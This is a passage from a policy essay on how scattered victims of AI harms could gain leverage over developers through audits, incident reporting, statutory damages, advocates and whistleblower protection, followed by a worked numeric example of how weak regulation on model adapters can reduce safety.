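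### Proposals for people who cannot organise

Copyright owners can watch for violations, prove them and make companies pay. Several proposals would give scattered victims a substitute for one or more of these abilities.

Independent auditors could examine a company on behalf of people who can't inspect it themselves. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no developer gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Evidence from industrial plants supports outside scrutiny, since Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to police themselves as promised when regulators watched them closely.

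The usual objection to audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor, who therefore has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from an industry levy, though it would need experts whom the developers also want to hire. Outside testing can also come late. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. Audits also miss what falls outside their scope, so an auditor who checks a company against a framework for catastrophic risks will learn nothing about how its chatbot treats suicidal users.

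A broader duty to report incidents could do for AI what the Toxics Release Inventory did for chemical plants. Developers might have to report how often their models gave instructions for self-harm or generated images undressing a real person. Researchers could then compare companies and see whose safeguards worked. Voluntary reporting hasn't provided the data for this. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The Frontier Model Forum said in February 2026 that its members had shared information about threats, but it didn't say which members had done so or what kinds of incident they had reported.

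Under such a duty, a company that looks harder for harm finds more and seems worse. The law would have to require a minimum level of searching, or it would reward companies for not looking. Searching conversations also invades users' privacy, and many people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want anyone to read. Regular tests by outsiders, using the same requests for every company, would avoid both problems but could miss failures that appear only after months of conversation.

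A right to sue for statutory damages would come closest to giving victims the power that copyright owners have. Suppose Grok made non-consensual sexual images of 180,000 people, and each could claim $1,000 without proving a loss. The claims would total $180 million, enough to interest lawyers even though few victims could afford to sue alone. The Take It Down Act gives victims no such right against platforms.

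The main argument against this proposal also comes from copyright takedowns, where companies that fear fixed penalties remove lawful material. A chatbot developer that owed a fixed sum for every harmful conversation about suicide might end all such conversations, including helpful ones. Statutory damages therefore suit fake nude pictures better than suicide, because the violation is fairly easy to define, while the cause of a suicide is often disputed. They also do little against a bankrupt company such as Character.AI, and nothing for people who might die in a future pandemic, who need protection before the harm happens.

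Someone could instead speak for the victims inside the company or before a regulator. A public advocate with a budget and the right to bring cases would make it easier for them to organise, and a company director representing them could object before a product came out. But the victims can't choose this person, so somebody else has to decide which victims count. An advocate who cares most about engineered pandemics might neglect lonely teenagers, and one appointed by a government may avoid embarrassing it. Easier organising could also lead companies to fight instead of making concessions, as in Maxwell and colleagues' model.

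Employees often know about a danger long before the public does, so protecting whistleblowers could help people who don't know they are at risk. Frances Haugen's documents revealed how Facebook's moderation favoured powerful users. SB 53 already gives employees of AI developers some protection. Of the nine companies on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. A policy alone isn't enough, though. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a critic.

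Companies can fairly object that a disclosure might reveal how to build a weapon or get past a safeguard, which is a reason to let employees report to a regulator through secure channels rather than to silence them. Legal protection has a more basic limit, since employees report what troubles them. If few of them worry about fake nude pictures, protection won't produce many warnings about that harm.

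### When weak regulation backfires

Some regulation could make AI less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies working on the same product. A developer builds a general model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can pay to make it safer, and they share the revenue. If a regulator sets a minimum standard only for the specialist, the developer may cut its own safety work, knowing that the specialist will have to do whatever else is needed to meet the standard.

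The following example uses the simplest version of their model with invented numbers. The companies split revenue equally throughout. Total revenue is four times the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds.

| Rule | Safety added by developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
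| Specialist must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2, specialist 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |

Without a rule, each company adds one unit of safety, because any more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If a rule requires the specialist to bring the product's safety level to 1.6, the developer can add nothing and still receive half the revenue. The developer then earns 3.2 instead of 3, while the specialist pays for all the safety work. The product becomes less safe, even though both companies obey the law, because the rule requires less than the two units they would have added without it.

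Setting a minimum for both companies prevents this and raises safety to 2.2. The developer earns slightly less in this example, but the combined profit rises from 6 to 6.36, so a different split could leave both better off. Laufer and colleagues conclude that well-placed rules can help companies commit to safety work that benefits them all. Anthropic made a related argument when it cited the lack of effective regulation as a reason for dropping its promise to pause, though its concern was competition from rivals, not the companies that adapt its models.

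The example assumes that companies invest in safety voluntarily because a safer product earns more. That may be true of a screening tool sold to hospitals, but it is much less true of an image tool that strangers use to undress women in photos, because the women aren't the customers. If protecting them brings in no revenue, an unregulated company has little financial reason to do it, so a weak rule has few existing safeguards to undermine. The risk that a rule backfires is therefore smallest for victims who have no business relationship with the company, provided that the rule binds both the developer and whoever adapts its model.
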